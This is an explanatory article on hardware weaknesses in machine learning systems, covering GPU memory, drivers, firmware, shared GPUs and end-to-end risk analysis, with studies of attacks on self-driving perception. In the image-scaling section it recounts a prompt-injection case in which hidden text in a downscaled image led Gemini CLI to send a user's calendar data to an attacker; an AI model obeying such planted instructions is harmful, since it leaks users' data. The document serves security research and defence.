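# Hardware vulnerabilities in machine learning systems and how to analyse risk from end to end

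## What a machine learning model runs on

Hardware vulnerabilities in machine learning systems are weaknesses in the machines that store and run a model, and in the low-level software that controls those machines. They allow a fault or an attacker to change a model's results, expose its data or stop it working, without altering users' inputs or the training data. Security researchers have studied such weaknesses in ordinary computers for decades. Work on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, is much newer, and a good part of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

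An end-to-end risk analysis traces how a fault or attack anywhere in a deployed system could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm is. The analyst first needs to know what the system consists of. The host platform is everything a model runs on: processors, memory, firmware, drivers, servers and the software that shares them among users. The pipeline is the chain of steps from incoming data through the model to an action or decision, along with the storage and machines that support it.

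### Following one request

Suppose a customer writes to a shop asking for a refund on a broken kettle. The shop uses a large language model that runs on servers rented from a cloud company. The model reads the message and can issue the refund itself by calling the shop's payment software.

The message goes first to ordinary server processors (CPUs). In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe how requests are handled at Microsoft, where they work. A gateway accepts the request, and a load balancer picks a server with free GPU capacity. The request then goes to that server's inference engine, the program that loads the model and runs requests through it.

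The CPU then converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for fragments of words. During this step, the message sits as plain text in main memory, the server's general-purpose memory. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that common engines convert the whole conversation again at every turn, because they need the tokens to look up which parts the model has already processed. Not every service does this work on the CPU. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes a tokenizer that runs on the GPU, and a model sharing an NVIDIA H100 with it did not slow down measurably. An analyst therefore has to find out where the conversion runs, because that determines which memory holds the customer's words.

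Next the tokens cross a bus, a connection between parts of the computer, to reach the GPU. Many servers use the general-purpose PCIe bus. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these GPUs, also sells a faster link called NVLink. Among the servers Chung and colleagues tested, GPUs exchanged data at 64 gigabytes per second over PCIe and 900 over NVLink.

For transfers like this, the GPU uses direct memory access, which lets it read and write main memory while the CPU does other things. If nothing restricted this access, a faulty or hijacked GPU could overwrite anything in the server's main memory. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* gives its purpose as keeping devices "within the boundaries they've been allotted". The IOMMU does not check what a device writes inside those boundaries. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues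 (2026) exploited this gap with the IOMMU switched on. They took control of a GPU, corrupted data that the GPU was allowed to write and the driver relied on, and gained full control of the server.

The arithmetic begins on the GPU. A model consists mainly of weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models Chung and colleagues tested, has about 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. The GPU must read practically all of them to produce one token. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 19.2 terabytes per second, so one pass over these weights takes about 7 milliseconds. The same pass over a 64-gigabyte-per-second PCIe link would take more than two seconds. Operators therefore load the weights into GPU memory once and leave them there while the service runs. If a bit flips in a weight, so that a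 stored 0 becomes 1 or the reverse, the GPU uses the wrong value for every later request until somebody reloads the model.

GPUs use two main kinds of memory. Graphics cards, workstations and some cloud servers use GDDR, which comes in separate chips soldered to the board around the GPU. The H100 and Rubin use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of stacked chips in the same package as the processor. The two are built differently enough that an attack shown on one may well fail on the other, so an inventory should record which kind each server has.

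The same GPU memory also holds data derived from the customer's messages, which stays there between replies. Inference engines keep intermediate results from earlier in a conversation to avoid computing them twice. Chung and colleagues report that in long sessions where a model repeatedly calls other software, over 95 per cent of each turn's input comes from this store.

Small, fast stores called caches sit between memory and the arithmetic circuits and hold copies of recently used data. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a data-centre GPU in which each cluster of arithmetic units has a private first-level cache and all clusters share a second-level one. CPU cores similarly share a large cache. Two programs that use the same cache can slow each other down, and one can infer something about what the other is doing by timing its own memory accesses.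 This is a side channel, which leaks information through timing, power use, radiation or shared resources instead of through outputs.

After each token, control returns to the CPU, where host software handles the choice of token, checks whether the reply has ended and launches the next step. Whoever controls the CPU's software can therefore replace a token that the GPU computed correctly. *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) describes a serving system without this loop through the CPU. A network card with its own processors puts requests straight into GPU memory, and the GPU does its own scheduling. In such a system, the network card could also corrupt a reply, and the CPU matters less.

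Many services then pass the finished reply through an output filter, which may be a set of rules or a smaller model trained to recognise unacceptable text. If the filter runs on the same server as the main model, one fault can corrupt both the reply and the check on it. Finally, the CPU sends the model's instruction to the shop's payment software, which issues the refund. If a fault has corrupted the instruction, the refund may go to the wrong customer or be a thousand times too large.

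### The privileged software underneath

The programs that handle the request run with limited privileges. They run on top of software that has far more control over the machine, and most of that software is not part of the model's own code.

The GPU driver is part of the operating system and runs on the CPU with full privileges. On NVIDIA hardware, according to Lin and colleagues, it allocates GPU memory, sends commands to the device and keeps processes apart. To keep them apart, it uses page tables, which record the physical memory each program may use. Programs use virtual addresses, and a unit on the GPU looks up the matching physical addresses in these tables. NVIDIA GPUs store the tables in GPU memory, on the same chips as the weights and the data of ordinary programs. The lookup unit applies whatever entry it finds, so a single altered entry can point one program at another program's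 memory.

Firmware is software that controls a device's hardware at a low level. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that firmware stays in the device when the power goes off. A server contains many pieces of firmware. NVIDIA GPUs have a small built-in processor whose firmware starts the GPU and manages its resources, and network cards and disks have their own firmware. Reinstalling the operating system generally leaves all of it in place.

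The most powerful firmware probably runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff administer a server remotely. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023), a BMC operates separately from the operating system, even when the server is shut down. The NSA, which issued that guidance with CISA, calls BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warns that intruders could use it to control a server while bypassing traditional security tools. Those tools mostly run inside the operating system, where the BMC's activity is not visible.

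Cloud companies also need software to divide one machine among several customers. A hypervisor splits a server into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Containers are lighter. Each one packages a program with the files it needs, but all containers on a server share the same operating-system core and therefore the same GPU driver. Microsoft's service runs its models in containers. When speed matters, a hypervisor can give a virtual machine direct use of a device, and the system then relies largely on the IOMMU to keep that device out of everyone else's memory.

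A co-tenant is another customer or process that shares the same physical hardware. Co-tenants may take turns on a GPU, use it at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, or share only the CPU and its caches. Sharing only the CPU can still slow a model greatly, even when the co-tenant isn't malicious. Siavashi and colleagues ran an ordinary file-compression program next to a language model on an H100 server. The model's output fell from 7,475 tokens per second to 1,961, and among the slowest one per cent of requests, the wait for a first token rose from 150 milliseconds to about 21 seconds. Reserving six CPU cores for the model helped considerably. In a separate test with different traffic, the loss with reserved cores was 16 per cent.

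### What a hardware weakness can cost

Security specialists sort losses under integrity, confidentiality and availability, and the same headings work for models.

A model loses integrity when its results are wrong. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that an attacker could cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent by flipping one bit in a weight's exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale.

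A loss of confidentiality means that weights or user data reach someone who should not have them. Lin and colleagues read a language model's weights out of GPU memory from another user's process, and took secret encryption keys the same way.

A service loses availability when it stops or becomes too slow to use. Ranganathan and colleagues examined 156 severe incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025 and attributed about 60 per cent to the inference engine and about 20 per cent to infrastructure failures, many of them bad servers. The infrastructure category also includes capacity shortages and faulty deployment settings, so broken hardware alone must account for a smaller share.

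A defence can prevent one loss but cause another, as memory protection shows. Error-correcting code (ECC) adds extra stored bits that let memory repair or report some bit flips. The usual scheme repairs one flipped bit in a group and detects two. According to NVIDIA (2023), when one of its data-centre GPUs detects an error it cannot repair, the driver terminates the affected program and stops using that part of memory. The shop's customer then gets no answer, which is usually better than a wrong refund. If the model helps to steer a vehicle, it is less clear whether no answer is better than a wrong one.

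ECC protects only stored bits, so it does not catch a wrong result from a defective arithmetic circuit. Enough simultaneous bit flips can also defeat it. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares research computing, warned its members of an attack called GPUThor that does this on GPUs.

### Accidents and attacks

Bits can flip and circuits can fail without an attack. Background radiation disturbs memory cells, parts wear out, and small variations in manufacturing leave some chips weaker than others. Following an industry scheme, Tung and colleagues sort such faults into four groups: those that don't affect the output, those the hardware corrects, those it detects but cannot correct, and those that cause silent data corruption, in which the machine uses a wrong value without reporting an error. According to figures they cite, silent data corruption caused 1.4 per cent of the unexpected GPU interruptions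 while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. That figure gives only a lower bound on how often it happened, because corruption that went unnoticed did not interrupt training.

An attacker can also cause a fault. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads memory rows so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A bit flipped this way looks the same as one flipped by accident, but accidents happen more or less anywhere, while an attacker can search for a useful location, choose the moment and try again after a failure. A low rate of accidental faults is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from attack.

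Attacks also differ in the access they require. Some require physical access, such as putting a probe on the wires between processor and memory or measuring power at the supply. Data-centre staff, repair contractors and suppliers have that access, but a remote customer does not. Other attacks need only running code. Lin and colleagues started from a GPU program with no special rights and located the page tables by timing the program's own memory allocations to detect when the driver created a new table. Anyone who can run a program on the same GPU could attempt such an attack. Attacking a BMC requires a network path to the controller, and CISA notes that organisations often neglect to separate the networks involved. The customer with the kettle can send only text, unless the service runs code on his behalf.

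### The vocabulary of risk

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines terms that apply to hardware with little adjustment. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, such as memory in which rapid reading flips bits. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through the system, such as a co-tenant running code to flip those bits, or a cosmic ray. Impact is the harm that would follow, such as refunds going to the wrong people or a competitor obtaining a copy of the weights.

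Likelihood has two parts, the chance that an event begins and the chance that it then causes harm. It always refers to a period, such as a year, and calling an event "likely" means little without one. Risk combines likelihood with impact, and NIST lets each organisation choose the formula.

Several vulnerabilities may matter only when exploited in sequence. The server takeover by Lin and colleagues needed memory whose bits could be flipped, page tables within reach of those flips, and a driver that relied on data the GPU could write. NIST calls such an ordered set of events a threat scenario, and considers it more useful to analyse vulnerabilities together than one at a time.

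Under the guide, analysts estimate likelihood differently for accidents and for attacks. For accidents they use records and other empirical data. An operator with thousands of GPUs, for example, can count memory errors per machine. For attacks they consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, on which there is seldom much data. Attackers may also respond to a defence by waiting, picking a less protected target or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. An estimate made before the operator installs a defence may therefore not hold afterwards.

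## How risk in a deployed system differs from risk in a model tested alone

Most tests of a machine learning model take place away from the machines and software that will surround it in use. A tester picks some inputs, runs the model on them and compares its outputs with the right answers. In symbols, this standalone evaluation measures

f(x; w)

where x is an input the tester has chosen, w stands for the weights as the developer trained them, and f is the calculation the model performs. A deployed system computes something longer:

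post(fₕ(pre(x); w′))

Here pre is everything that happens to the input before it reaches the model, and post is everything that happens to the output afterwards. The letter h stands for the state of the hardware and software libraries that do the arithmetic, and w′ for the weights that memory actually holds. The two formulas are sure to give the same result only under the conditions that standalone testing assumes: pre and post change nothing, the hardware computes correctly, and w′ equals w.

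### The missing terms

When the shop's customer writes about his kettle, pre converts the message into tokens and shrinks any photograph he attaches. It also adds the shop's instructions and perhaps the customer's order history. Anyone who can alter that history can influence the model without writing to it.

The h in fₕ matters even when nothing is broken. Computers round their results after each step, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. GPU libraries choose different orders for different chips and workloads. These differences are usually tiny and change a reply only when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, whereas a defective circuit can produce an error of any size.

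The deployed weights w′ can differ from the tested weights w for ordinary reasons. Operators often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, and a server may load an outdated version by mistake. Bit flips are a less ordinary cause, and a single flip was enough to ruin a model in the Toronto experiments.

Post-processing is the last stage. It chooses each token, filters the reply and turns it into an instruction for the payment software, which applies its own rules. If those rules forbid any refund above the purchase price, the software blocks a £30,000 refund on a £30 kettle and the shop loses nothing. A £30 refund on a kettle that works looks like a much smaller error, but it passes this rule and costs the shop £30.

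The final measure therefore has to be harm rather than model error. The error rate counts wrong outputs, but the shop loses money through wrong actions, and the rest of the pipeline determines which outputs become actions. The formulas also cover only answers, so they miss failures such as leaking a customer's data or taking an hour to reply, which can happen even when every answer is correct.

Some of the gap comes from how people build these systems. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) contrast a research pipeline, which typically runs by hand on one computer with a fixed dataset, with a production pipeline, which runs automatically on a cluster with live data. They list 15 assets in the production pipeline, including the trained model, but none is a memory chip, a driver or a management controller.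 They argue that the popular toolkits for testing a model's robustness cannot measure a system's risk because they don't account for how its owner has deployed it.

### When the rest of the system absorbs an error

Research on self-driving cars offers some of the best measurements of the gap between model error and harm, because researchers can count both how many camera frames a vision model misses a stop sign in and how often the car runs the sign. Few researchers used to count how often the car ran it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that researchers had tested only 25.4 per cent of published attacks and defences on a whole driving system. The figure for attacks on drones was 100 per cent.

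Shen and colleagues ran three published attacks in a simulator. Each covers a stop sign with a printed pattern that makes the vision model overlook it. They tested 45 scenarios, combining five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour with three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. All three attacks were very effective at fooling the vision model. One of them, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90 per cent of frames within 10 metres. Yet ShapeShifter made the car run the sign only at 10 miles per hour, and the other two attacks never made it run the sign.

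The main reason was the tracker, the part of the driving software that keeps a record of objects from one frame to the next. A tracker starts a record once the vision model has detected an object in several frames in a row, and deletes it only after the model has failed to detect the object for several frames in a row. The tracker had usually recorded the sign before the simulated car was close enough for the pattern to work. At 10 miles per hour the car spent more frames near the sign, which gave ShapeShifter enough time to make the tracker delete its record.

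*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how often four vision models missed printed stop signs filmed at different distances on a real road, then fed those rates into a simulated car. Across five pairings of attack and model, the overall success rate against the model ranged from 5.2 to 71.2 per cent, but the car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. One attack had an overall success rate of 53.1 per cent, yet the model still detected the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the model usually detected the sign while the car still had room to brake.

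Zero violations is weak evidence that the system is safe. The team ran each case ten times per speed, and zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of about one in four. The simulator also dropped detections at random, frame by frame, but real misses probably come in streaks, and long streaks are what make a tracker drop a sign.

The protection also depended on the attacker ignoring the rest of the car. When the same team redesigned the attacks for the distances at which the car must decide whether to brake, the rate of violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Changing the car also weakened the protection. With gentler braking and a tracker that drops an object after five missed frames, one of the original attacks succeeded in half the runs. An older attack, which prints a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt, caused collisions in about 47 per cent of runs without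 any redesign.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands, driven at 5 miles per hour across the roof of a car park. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three attempts, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The average therefore describes none of the cars, because one was reliably vulnerable to two attacks and the other three resisted every attack tested.

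The team also found that three of the four cars remember a sign until they have driven past it. A car that had seen a sign for one second still registered it after the experimenters had hidden it for a minute. Because of this memory, an attack must fool the vision model every time to hide a real sign, but only once to make the car register a fake one. If a car has n separate chances to recognise a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability p each time, independently, then hiding works with probability pⁿ and faking with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 50 per cent and five chances, hiding works 3.1 per cent of the time and faking 96.9 per cent, whereas testing the vision model alone would give 50 per cent for both.

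Memory doesn't explain all the failures. The only car without it resisted every attack, while two attacks succeeded on a car that had it. The experimenters also designed their patterns on public vision models because they could not inspect the carmakers' own. Many of the patterns may therefore have failed to fool the carmakers' vision models. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that there is little research on why attacks on a model fail to cause system failures. An analyst who relies on a pipeline to absorb errors should know which part absorbs them and check that it still does so after the next software update.

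### When small errors grow

A tracker smooths out intermittent errors but carries forward errors that point the same way in every frame. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, exploited this in a system where cars share what their sensors detect. Their attacker controls one car and sends a victim car false data that makes a nearby vehicle appear up to half a metre from its true position. After a few frames, the victim's tracker is wrong by about 1.4 metres. The component that predicts where other vehicles will go then turns this into an error of 3 to 5 metres, about a lane's width or more.

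In a simulator where the victim car could react, the attack made it brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. On average, the car lost about half its speed within a second. In ten other runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the attack made it appear to be out of the way. The victim braked late in four of those runs. Existing defences caught fewer than 13 per cent of attacks like these, because they look for large discrepancies and a half-metre discrepancy is small. The team's own detector, which monitored only safety-relevant objects, caught all 22. The experiment used academic driving software and gave the attacker a copy of the vision model, so the rates may not carry over to commercial cars. But it shows that every frame in a dangerous sequence can pass a test that checks frames one at a time.

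Simulated cars crash even when nobody attacks them, so measuring harm requires a baseline. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) sent false messages between simulated vehicles, and in every attack case some vehicles received speed commands based on them. Yet a run that combined the attacks ended with 66 collisions, the same number as a run without attacks. Seven of the 66 involved the attack, so it seems to have caused some collisions and prevented others. Comparing totals would therefore miss the harm, and counting altered commands would overstate it. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that reason in words, accounts for the baseline by subtracting the deviation that occurs without an attack. *KG-ASG* (2026) reports that attacks usually succeed less often when the car can brake or steer than when researchers replay a fixed drive, so success rates from the two kinds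 of test are not comparable.

### A picture that changes on its way to the model

Some attacks are possible only because of the components around the model. Many vision models accept images of only one size, so a practical system has to resize pictures first, as *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) explains. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that resizing can turn one picture into another.

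If a model accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, a photograph of 896 by 896 must be shrunk first. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of 16 and discards the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can make them form a wolf while the other 94 per cent still show a sheep. Smoother methods blend neighbouring pixels, but they often give most of the weight to a few, and an attacker can concentrate on those.

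Xiao and colleagues made a picture that people would take for a sheep but that turned into a wolf when shrunk to the model's input size. Baidu's image recognition service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The team also fooled services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. None of these revealed how it shrank images, but only a few methods are in common use, so the team could try them in turn. Hardening the model wouldn't have helped, since it correctly recognised the wolf in the shrunken image. Testing the model alone on images that are already the right size skips the resizing step.

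By 2025, attackers could use the same weakness to steal private data as well as to make a model mislabel a sheep. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits hid written instructions in a picture that looked harmless at full size but revealed the words when shrunk. When a user gave the picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, it followed the instructions and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. It sent the data through Zapier, a service that connects applications, and a default setting approved every action without asking the user. The firm got the scaling attack to work on five other products, including Google Assistant.

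No part of this system malfunctioned. The software shrank the image as designed, the model read the text correctly, and Zapier performed an action its settings allowed. The attack needed one weakness in preprocessing and another in postprocessing, and fixing either could have stopped it. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the image the model receives, and requiring explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

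In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) had already published a defence for the scaling step that they say prevents every variant of the attack, but these products evidently had not adopted it. Libraries also implement the same shrinking method differently, and Trail of Bits had to work out which implementation each product used before it could attack. A routine library update could therefore introduce or remove the weakness without any change to the model. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, extends the idea to audio conversion and other preprocessing.

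### Filters that give away what they protect

Components that operators add for safety can leak information too. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studied filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data. Such a filter blocks any reply that matches the training data, so a user who sees a blocked reply can infer that the model was trained on that text.

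An attacker can use a filter that blocks text matching the training data to recover a secret piece by piece. Suppose the training data contains a file with a private encryption key, and the attacker knows the standard words that begin such files. He asks the model to repeat those words followed by a guess at the next character. If the filter blocks any match of that length, it blocks only the right guess. Keys in this format use 64 different characters, so each character takes at most 64 attempts, and a key of 1,600 characters takes at most about 100,000 requests. Experiments have shown that such attacks can reconstruct a key exactly even when the model has not memorised it, so testing the model alone would miss this risk.

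The other main example concerns differential privacy, a way of training that mathematically limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Many developers first remove near-duplicates from the training data. If one person's record resembles a hundred others, its presence may determine whether those others stay in. Adding or removing that record can then change the dataset in a hundred places. The developer calculated the privacy guarantee for a change in one place, so it no longer holds, even though the training procedure itself is sound.

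### Would a real attacker bother?

A long list of possible attacks is a poor guide to which ones are likely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues from industrial cases that people who want to defeat a machine learning system mostly use simple tricks. Many academic attacks instead compute gradients, which means working out mathematically how each small change to an input would shift the model's answer. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) concludes that most companies should not pay for models hardened against such attacks, because an attacker with enough access to mount one usually has an easier route. For example, someone who can secretly alter a patient's scan could more easily alter the diagnosis in the patient's record.

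They support this with a simple model of cost. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy that hardening gives up. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, its expected cost per prediction is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

A hardened model makes its usual mistakes on attackers' inputs and everyone else's alike, so it costs

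cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

When the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the hardened model breaks even at z = Ap, where z is the accuracy lost to hardening, A is the original model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95 per cent accuracy and one attack in every hundred inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, before counting the extra cost of training.

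The result depends heavily on how much damage an attack does. If a successful attack does 100 times the damage of an ordinary mistake, the break-even point in the same equations is about 48 percentage points. Raff and colleagues accept that the damage can differ this much, as when a fraudster moves a loan out of the courts' reach. Their view that most companies can wait therefore depends mainly on attacks being rare, and the frequencies they assign to different attacks are their own judgements. They make exceptions for governments, banks, companies whose models go into other people's products, and anyone who has already suffered a data theft.

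Hardware attacks seem easy to dismiss in the same way, because the customer who wants an undeserved refund could more easily lie about the kettle. A Rowhammer attack on a GPU requires vulnerable memory, code running on the right machine, and detailed knowledge of the memory's layout.

But the argument depends on attackers having an easier route, and some may not. A co-tenant already has code on the machine, and the isolation between customers may be all that separates that code from a neighbour's data. The potential gain is also larger. Lin and colleagues gained control of a whole server, which is valuable to an attacker whether or not it runs a model. Taking over a server this way is an ordinary break-in that starts on a GPU, so evidence about how rarely people attack models has little bearing on it.

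The dismissal rests partly on a judgement by Raff and colleagues that the frequency of white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, is close to zero. Hardware attacks weaken that judgement, because stealing weights from GPU memory gives an attacker much of that knowledge. If a model's developers publish its weights, an attacker can get them without stealing them.

Defending a deployed system also has different drawbacks from defending a model alone. Memory protection or a dedicated server costs money and may reduce speed, but it doesn't make the model less accurate. Since z is then zero, the defence is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs. Some of these defences also catch accidental faults, which can happen even when nobody has a motive to attack.

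For a company that rents whole servers and runs no customers' code, a deliberate hardware attack is probably far less likely than a stolen password or a message that tricks the model into issuing a refund. An operator that shares GPUs with strangers, or holds weights that a foreign government would like to have, has much more reason to worry. Operators have to examine the whole pipeline to find out which case applies to them, because testing the model alone doesn't show who else uses the machine.

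### Why standalone tests are still worth running

Testing whole systems is expensive. Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 for one self-driving test vehicle, and a research group also needs a test track and months of engineering, and risks a crash. Simulation is cheaper and safer, but each simulation run in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* still took three to four hours. The simulator also has to resemble real driving. When Shen and colleagues compared 20 real drives with simulated ones, the vision model's detections had an average correlation of 0.75. That is fairly close, but the comparison covers only one attack and doesn't test how well the simulator predicts crashes.

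A standalone test needs only the model and a set of inputs, so another laboratory can repeat it and compare the results directly. System tests are comparable only when they use the same scenario and measure of harm, because a different speed or tracker setting can reverse the outcome. Standalone tests also help locate faults. If a car runs a stop sign, the cause may be the camera, the vision model, the tracker or the brakes, and testing the model separately shows whether it is the cause.

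Tests of a model alone are much more useful when the tester records the conditions that matter to the rest of the system. In the stop-sign experiments, the overall success rate of 53.1 per cent was misleading. Breaking the same measurements down by distance and comparing them with the car's stopping distance showed why the attack failed. The equivalent for the shop would be to sort the model's mistakes by the payment they would trigger instead of just counting them.

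Standalone results can also help to check the machine itself. An operator can regularly run a fixed set of inputs with known outputs on the live server, bypassing the surrounding software. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, h or w′ has changed, and the operator should investigate. This check takes a few requests an hour, but it will miss any corruption that affects only inputs outside the set.

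## Mapping the system: assets, attackers and shared hardware

To trace a fault from end to end, an analyst needs a map of the system that shows where each part runs, what it holds and who can reach it. Drawing one takes five steps:

1. Draw the path that the data takes.
2. Place each step on a physical machine.
3. List the assets on each machine.
4. Mark the trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parties that do not fully trust each other.
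5. Record who administers each layer.

### Drawing the map

The analyst first traces the path of a single request, which for the shop runs from the customer's message through the model to the refund. The analyst then adds the data that moves without a customer's request, such as new weights, software updates, backups and logs. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that operators often have to log users' requests and the model's replies, so the message about the kettle may remain in a log long after the GPU has discarded it. The databases that a model consults are usually on a company's own systems or in a cloud, so the shop's order history may be in a different building from the model.

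Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, which make a good first sketch. The access zone receives requests, the computing zone runs models, the data storage zone keeps weights and datasets, and staff use the management zone to configure and monitor the rest. A zone can contain thousands of servers, so it is too coarse for the second step.

In that step the analyst records the server, the processor, the type of memory and anyone else who can use the same hardware. A cloud customer often can't name the server, because a scheduler (software that assigns work to machines) selects it and may select a different one the next day. In that case the map should record the scheduler's rules: which types of server it may use, whether it can put other customers' work on the same server, and where it sends extra requests at busy times. A shop that rents whole GPUs for most of the year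 and shared ones in the weeks before Christmas needs a separate entry for each arrangement.

If a model is too large for one GPU, the map also needs entries for the links between GPUs. Data centres use NVLink within a rack of servers and networks such as InfiniBand between racks. Many of these networks let one machine read or write another's memory directly. In *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, a draft of NIST guidance for supercomputers, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) accept that encrypting traffic inside such a system may not be practical, and suggest a private network instead. Anyone who gets onto that network can read what crosses it, so the map should show which links carry unencrypted data.

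For the third step, five kinds of asset cover most systems: weights, users' data, keys, library code and availability. Keys include passwords and other credentials, such as the one that lets the shop's server call the payment software. Library code means the inference engine and its mathematical libraries, and a change to this code can affect every model on the machine. Availability has no location, so the analyst notes what stops when each machine fails and how long the business can wait.

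The list of assets should include every copy of the model's weights. Weights typically exist in central storage, on the server's disk, in main memory while they load, and in GPU memory. An attacker who wants to steal them needs only the least protected copy, while one who wants to corrupt the model's replies has to change the copy in GPU memory or one that the server will load later.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" that helps with the fourth step. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights from theft and sabotage, and operators want to protect the data centre from malicious code that tenants bring in. One company can hold two of these roles. If the shop runs a model with public weights, nobody needs to keep them secret, but a changed weight does just as much damage.

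Most of the boundaries a hardware analysis adds lie inside a single server: between two virtual machines, between a container and the driver, or between the GPU and main memory. The analyst should write down what enforces each one, such as a hypervisor, page tables or an IOMMU, beside it on the map. If nobody can say what enforces a boundary, the map should show the two sides as one area.

The last step is to record who can change each layer, including anyone who can push an update to it. The draft by Guo and colleagues gives some rules to check actual access against. Only administrators should be able to log in to the management and storage zones, ordinary users should reach only the servers the scheduler has assigned them, and access to one zone should not automatically give access to another.

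Part of the shop's map might look like this:

| Place | What it holds | Who else uses the hardware | Who administers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway server | Messages, keys for encrypted connections | Other cloud customers, in separate virtual machines | Shop (software), cloud company (hypervisor) |
| Model server, CPU side | Messages as plain text, inference engine, payment credential | Unknown: ask the cloud company | Shop (containers), cloud company (driver, hypervisor) |
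| Model server, GPU | Weights, recent conversations, running library code | The shop's own output filter; others unknown | Cloud company |
| Storage | Original copy of the weights, logs | Other cloud customers | Cloud company |
| Management controller and its network | Control over power, firmware and start-up | Controllers of other servers, on the same network | Cloud company's staff and contractors |

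The entries marked "unknown" are useful, because they tell the shop what to ask the cloud company.

### Ways to share a GPU

The simplest arrangement is to give each job a whole GPU. Microsoft calls this the traditional model on its cloud and says it provides strong isolation, but a small job leaves much of an expensive chip idle. Operators share GPUs to avoid that waste, and each way of sharing isolates different things.

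With time-slicing, programs take turns on the GPU. *Time-slicing*, a page in the documentation for Kubernetes, widely used software that assigns containers to servers, warns that this provides "No memory isolation". This means that all the containers draw on one pool of GPU memory, so a container that takes too much can affect the others. Page tables still prevent one program from directly reading another's data, but data from several programs sits in the same memory chips at the same time, which matters for any attack that gets around the page tables. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* recommends time-slicing where full isolation may not be necessary, for example when several users are testing prototypes.

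Programs that run at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) each have their own memory addresses, according to NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads*, but a fatal error in one spreads to the others and can force the whole GPU to reset. An administrator can cap each program's share of the processors and its memory use. The caps do not divide up the caches or memory bandwidth, so programs can still slow each other down and observe each other's timing. Google Cloud considers MPS best for cooperating processes that act as a single application. Two unrelated customers sharing a GPU through MPS are therefore a problem on the system map, even before the analyst considers any attack.

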